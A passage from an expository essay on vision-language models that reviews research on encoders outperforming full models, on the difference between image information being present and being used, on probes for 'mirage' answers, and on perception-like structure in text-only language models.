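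Models also often recall facts less well from a picture than from a name. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues) reports that many vision-language models are worse at recalling facts than the language models they are built on. When a user types "Eiffel Tower", the model can start retrieving what it knows about the tower. When the user uploads a photograph, the model first has to form a representation of the tower, and this may happen too late in the network for the usual retrieval to work. This is what one would expect if the picture doesn't enter as a caption, since people also have to recognise a building before they can remember who designed it.

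### Encoders that do better than the whole model

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested image encoders on their own and then as parts of vision-language models. In these models, a trained projector connected each encoder to Vicuna, the backbone of LLaVA-1.5. The encoder and Vicuna were left unchanged, so the encoder was identical in both tests. The table gives the results for DINOv2, and the last column gives the whole model's results with a blank image.

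| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer to the camera | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching the same point in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Matching the same part of two similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Matching artistic style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
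| Finding the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

The encoder had help that the whole model did not. In the matching tasks, the researchers selected the marked points and compared the encoder's embeddings for them, while the whole model had to find the marks in the picture, compare them and answer with the right letter. For the distance task, the researchers trained an extra network to read depth from the encoder. Part of the gap therefore comes from extra work that only the whole model had to do. The whole model scored 17.0% on a task with four options, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it favoured certain letters. Its mix of answers was similar with a real image and a blank one.

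Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder together with the rest of the system. The pattern therefore doesn't seem to come from unfairly judging a backbone that has never adjusted to pictures.

Fu and colleagues could still do the tasks using the image tokens from most layers of the backbone, so the information was still present there. The largest drops in performance came in the last layer. Liu and colleagues report an earlier decline, but they used different models and mostly different tasks, and measured the values specifically.

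To find the weak point, Fu and colleagues trained the encoder, the projector and the backbone separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. Training the backbone helped most on nearly every task. In the matching tasks, it also increased the backbone's attention to the marked points. Adding up to ten trained embeddings to the prompt helped very little, so unclear instructions were probably not the main problem.

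*Blinded by Language* (2025) compares multimodal models with their own vision encoders on a wider range of tests. The multimodal models were 10 to 15% less accurate at recognising objects but considerably better at counting and at judging relations between things. The paper attributes part of the deficit to multimodal models having to write out their answers, which can lose them points for the wrong format.

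Format is unlikely to explain the whole deficit. *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification* (2025) cites earlier research in which GPT-4V, now an old model, identified 60.6% of pictures from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, while CLIP identified 74.8%. Multimodal models still trailed their encoders when researchers cut the list to 20 categories and read off the probability a model gave each one instead of asking it to write a name. *NEMO* (2024) also found that most multimodal models recognised objects less well than their encoders, with one slight exception when the objects had unusual attributes.

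The gains on counting and relations are easier to understand, because CLIP alone gives a picture and a sentence a single similarity score, whereas a backbone can combine information from many patches. Takishita, Gala and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* by disabling parts of the attention in three models that use CLIP. Adding a language model therefore makes some visual information harder to extract and some easier.

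### Present and used

Information about a property is present in a model's internal state if someone could work out the property from that state alone. The model uses the information if changing it would change the model's answer. Information can be present without being used.

Liu and colleagues measured both on questions about artistic style, in which a model has to choose which of two pictures matches a third. LLaVA-OneVision was right 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Choosing the picture whose values were more similar to the third's was right 81.1% of the time, though some of those choices were presumably lucky, since there were only two options. On 33.3% of the questions, comparing values gave the right answer and the model gave the wrong one. If the model's answers had been unrelated to the values, this would have happened on about 37.5% of them. So the model's answers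 depended only slightly, if at all, on the information about style in the values.

Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved the accuracy of several families of models without further training. They used attention in the models' deeper layers to find the relevant regions of a picture, then masked other parts. The models had apparently located the evidence without fully using it. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) tests separately whether a model's internal state contains the image information and whether the model uses it. The first test tries to reconstruct the image from that internal state, and the second uses pictures that conflict with the model's prior knowledge.

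Directly changing the internal state provides better evidence of use. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) identified directions in the embeddings that correspond to visual concepts. Shifting the embeddings along these directions could make a model treat a red flower as blue. However, the shift might only make the model more likely to write "blue", and the same concern applies to the experiment that made Qwen2.5-Omni label every clip angry. The evidence would be more convincing if the model also matched the altered flower to a blue vase without being asked about colour.

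Whether a model perceives something in an image seems to depend more on whether it uses the information than on whether the information is present. Lewis's conditions, as extended to models, require a state that controls what the model says or does about the scene. Cells in the human visual system can respond to flicker that is too fast for the person to see. Similarly, DINOv2's ability to support matching doesn't show that a model built on it perceives which points match. Even if the encoder itself perceives the matches, the part of the model that answers a user's questions doesn't.

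### Probing for mirages

If a model gives the same answer with and without an image, its internal state might reveal whether it used the image. *Mirage Probes* tests this with Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The researchers put questions from medical and academic tests to each model with and without the picture, then labelled the answer that came with the picture:

- "Mirage-like" means that the model gave the same answer both times, in similar words.
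- "Non-mirage-like" means that without the picture, the model expressed uncertainty or said that it couldn't answer.

They also reworded each question four times. When some wordings led to a mirage-like answer and others did not, they paired one of each, with the same picture and nearly the same question. They trained probes on these pairs to predict from the model's internal state whether the answer was labeled mirage-like. The table gives the accuracy of the main linear probes for all tests together and for VQA-RAD, the radiology test. Guessing would score 50%.

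| What the classifier receives | Ovis, all tests | Ovis, VQA-RAD | Qwen, all tests | Qwen, VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the words of the answer | 64.9% | 61.9% | 52.2% | 59.1% |
| Internal state with the picture | 72.2% | 75.0% | 61.2% | 72.0% |
| Difference between the states with and without it | 91.8% | 97.4% | 77.4% | 96.0% |

The strong result in the last row could come from the probe detecting that the model had declined to answer. The label depends on the answer the model gave without the picture, and the difference includes the internal state from that same run. When the model writes "I can't see an image", its state will differ from the one it has when it describes a lung.

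The middle row avoids this problem and shows a weaker signal. Its probes beat a classifier that received only the words by seven to nine points across all tests, and by more on VQA-RAD. On MedXpertQA, another medical test, the probe for Ovis scored 68.0% and the words-only classifier scored 66.7%.

The label is a poor guide to whether the model used the picture. Suppose a model guesses "no" when asked about pneumonia without an X-ray, then uses the X-ray to correctly answer "no" in similar words. The researchers would label this mirage-like. If the X-ray had changed the answer to "yes", they would have called the case ambiguous and left it out, although a changed answer is the clearest sign that the picture mattered. They kept this scheme because the probes were substantially less accurate when such cases were counted as mirages, or when the non-mirages were labelled another way.

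They found no signal in the vision encoder or the projector. This was inevitable for the matched pairs, because both questions in a pair came with the same picture and the encoder doesn't receive the question.

*Mirage Probes* also suggests two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the question alone. In the other, it forms a false image internally and answers from that, which would be like a person imagining an X-ray. The evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the wording of the questions reveals little about the answers. Nobody has yet found the false image, and the researchers call their account a hypothesis and their evidence correlational. Most plausibly, the probes detect how likely the model is to answer a given wording without a picture, which doesn't show whether it used the picture it had.

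### Sensory structure in models that only read

Some of the structure that researchers look for in vision models also appears in models that have never received an image. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung gave Wikipedia captions to Qwen3, a family of text-only models, and the matching pictures to DINOv2, a vision model. They then compared which items each model treated as similar.

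For each caption, they found the k other captions with the most similar embeddings in Qwen3. For the matching picture, they found the k pictures that were most similar in DINOv2. The alignment between the two models is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

alignment = average over all items of (shared neighbours ÷ k).

If k is 10 and the two lists for an item have three neighbours in common, that item scores 0.3. With 1,024 items, unrelated lists would score about 0.01 on average. The measure doesn't compare a caption's embedding with a picture's directly, so it works even if the two models' embeddings contain completely different numbers.

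Asking Qwen3 to imagine seeing what a caption described raised its alignment with DINOv2 and lowered its alignment with an audio encoder. Asking it to imagine hearing the scene had the opposite effect. These effects appeared only when the researchers averaged Qwen3's internal states over text it generated about the caption. When they used only the embedding of the prompt and caption, the instruction to imagine lowered the alignment.

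One caption described a Thai dish of fried rice in an omelette. Without a cue, Qwen3 wrote about where people eat the dish, and the nearest captions included ones about a Sri Lankan lizard and a South Korean cultural centre. When asked to see the dish, the model wrote about shrimp, egg and sauce, and the nearest captions were about other food. Alignment fell when the researchers removed the sensory words from the model's text. It also fell when they added random visual words to the captions, so the visual words had to fit the scene.

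The cue also slightly improved Qwen3's answers to yes-or-no questions about pictures when it was given only captions. Telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its overall score from 64.78 to 67.14.

None of this shows that Qwen3 sensed anything. The prompt to "see" changes what the model writes, but the model still receives only the caption. A librarian blind from birth could sort photographs by their captions and group most of the food together, as a sighted colleague would, but only because somebody else had looked at the photographs and described them accurately. If someone replaced the picture of fried rice with one of a bicycle and left the caption alone, DINOv2's embedding would change and Qwen3's would not.

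Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, compared four text-only models with people rather than with an encoder. They gave the models short prompts about colours, musical tones, tastes and emotions, and measured the distances between the resulting embeddings at each layer. They then checked whether pairs that people judge to be very different were also far apart in the models. They also mapped the embeddings and the human judgments, and rotated one map to see how closely it fitted the other.

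In the best layers, the colours formed a ring much like the colour wheel, and the tones formed an arc from low to high. The structure was weak in the early layers, clearest in the intermediate ones and weaker again towards the end. It lasted longest for emotion and disappeared first for taste.

The prompts supplied some of this structure. Singh and Chopra named tones by frequency in hertz and colours by codes such as #9B081A, in which each pair of characters gives the amount of red, green or blue (here 155, 8 and 26 out of 255). A model that had learned what the codes mean could arrange the colours by their numbers, and it could order the tones just by knowing which number is larger. For emotion, the human data came from ratings of words, so the study compared how people and models handle words.

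*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports weaker results for colour. It compares text-only models' representations of colours with CIE-LAB, a standard colour space in which distances roughly match how different colours look to people. The alignment was weak, and where it appeared, it peaked in the middle layers and collapsed at the output. The models organised colours more by how languages name them than by how they look.

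Singh and Chopra warn that their results are not evidence of human-like perception. A colour wheel printed in a textbook also has the right structure, and Chalmers allows that even a mind without senses could have such structural knowledge. The ring would be part of perceiving a colour only if a coloured thing determined where on the ring the model's current state lies.

### What can be settled from inside

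Internal measurements are most useful for locating a failure. Suppose a model calls a green banana yellow. If a probe can detect "green" in the encoder and most of the backbone, the model received the colour information but did not use it in its answer, so training the backbone may help. If no probe can detect the colour, the encoder may have lost it, or may encode it in a form the probes can't read. If researchers change the colour in the model's internal state and its answers to several different questions change to match, that is good evidence that the model uses the information.

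The same tests would work on text. A probe could presumably read the temperature from the embeddings for "21.5 °C", and changing those embeddings could change the model's advice about what to wear. Passing the tests therefore shows that the model uses an input to produce its answer, whether that input is an image or text.

No probe can recover information that was never in the model's input, such as whether a camera or an image generator produced a given set of pixels.
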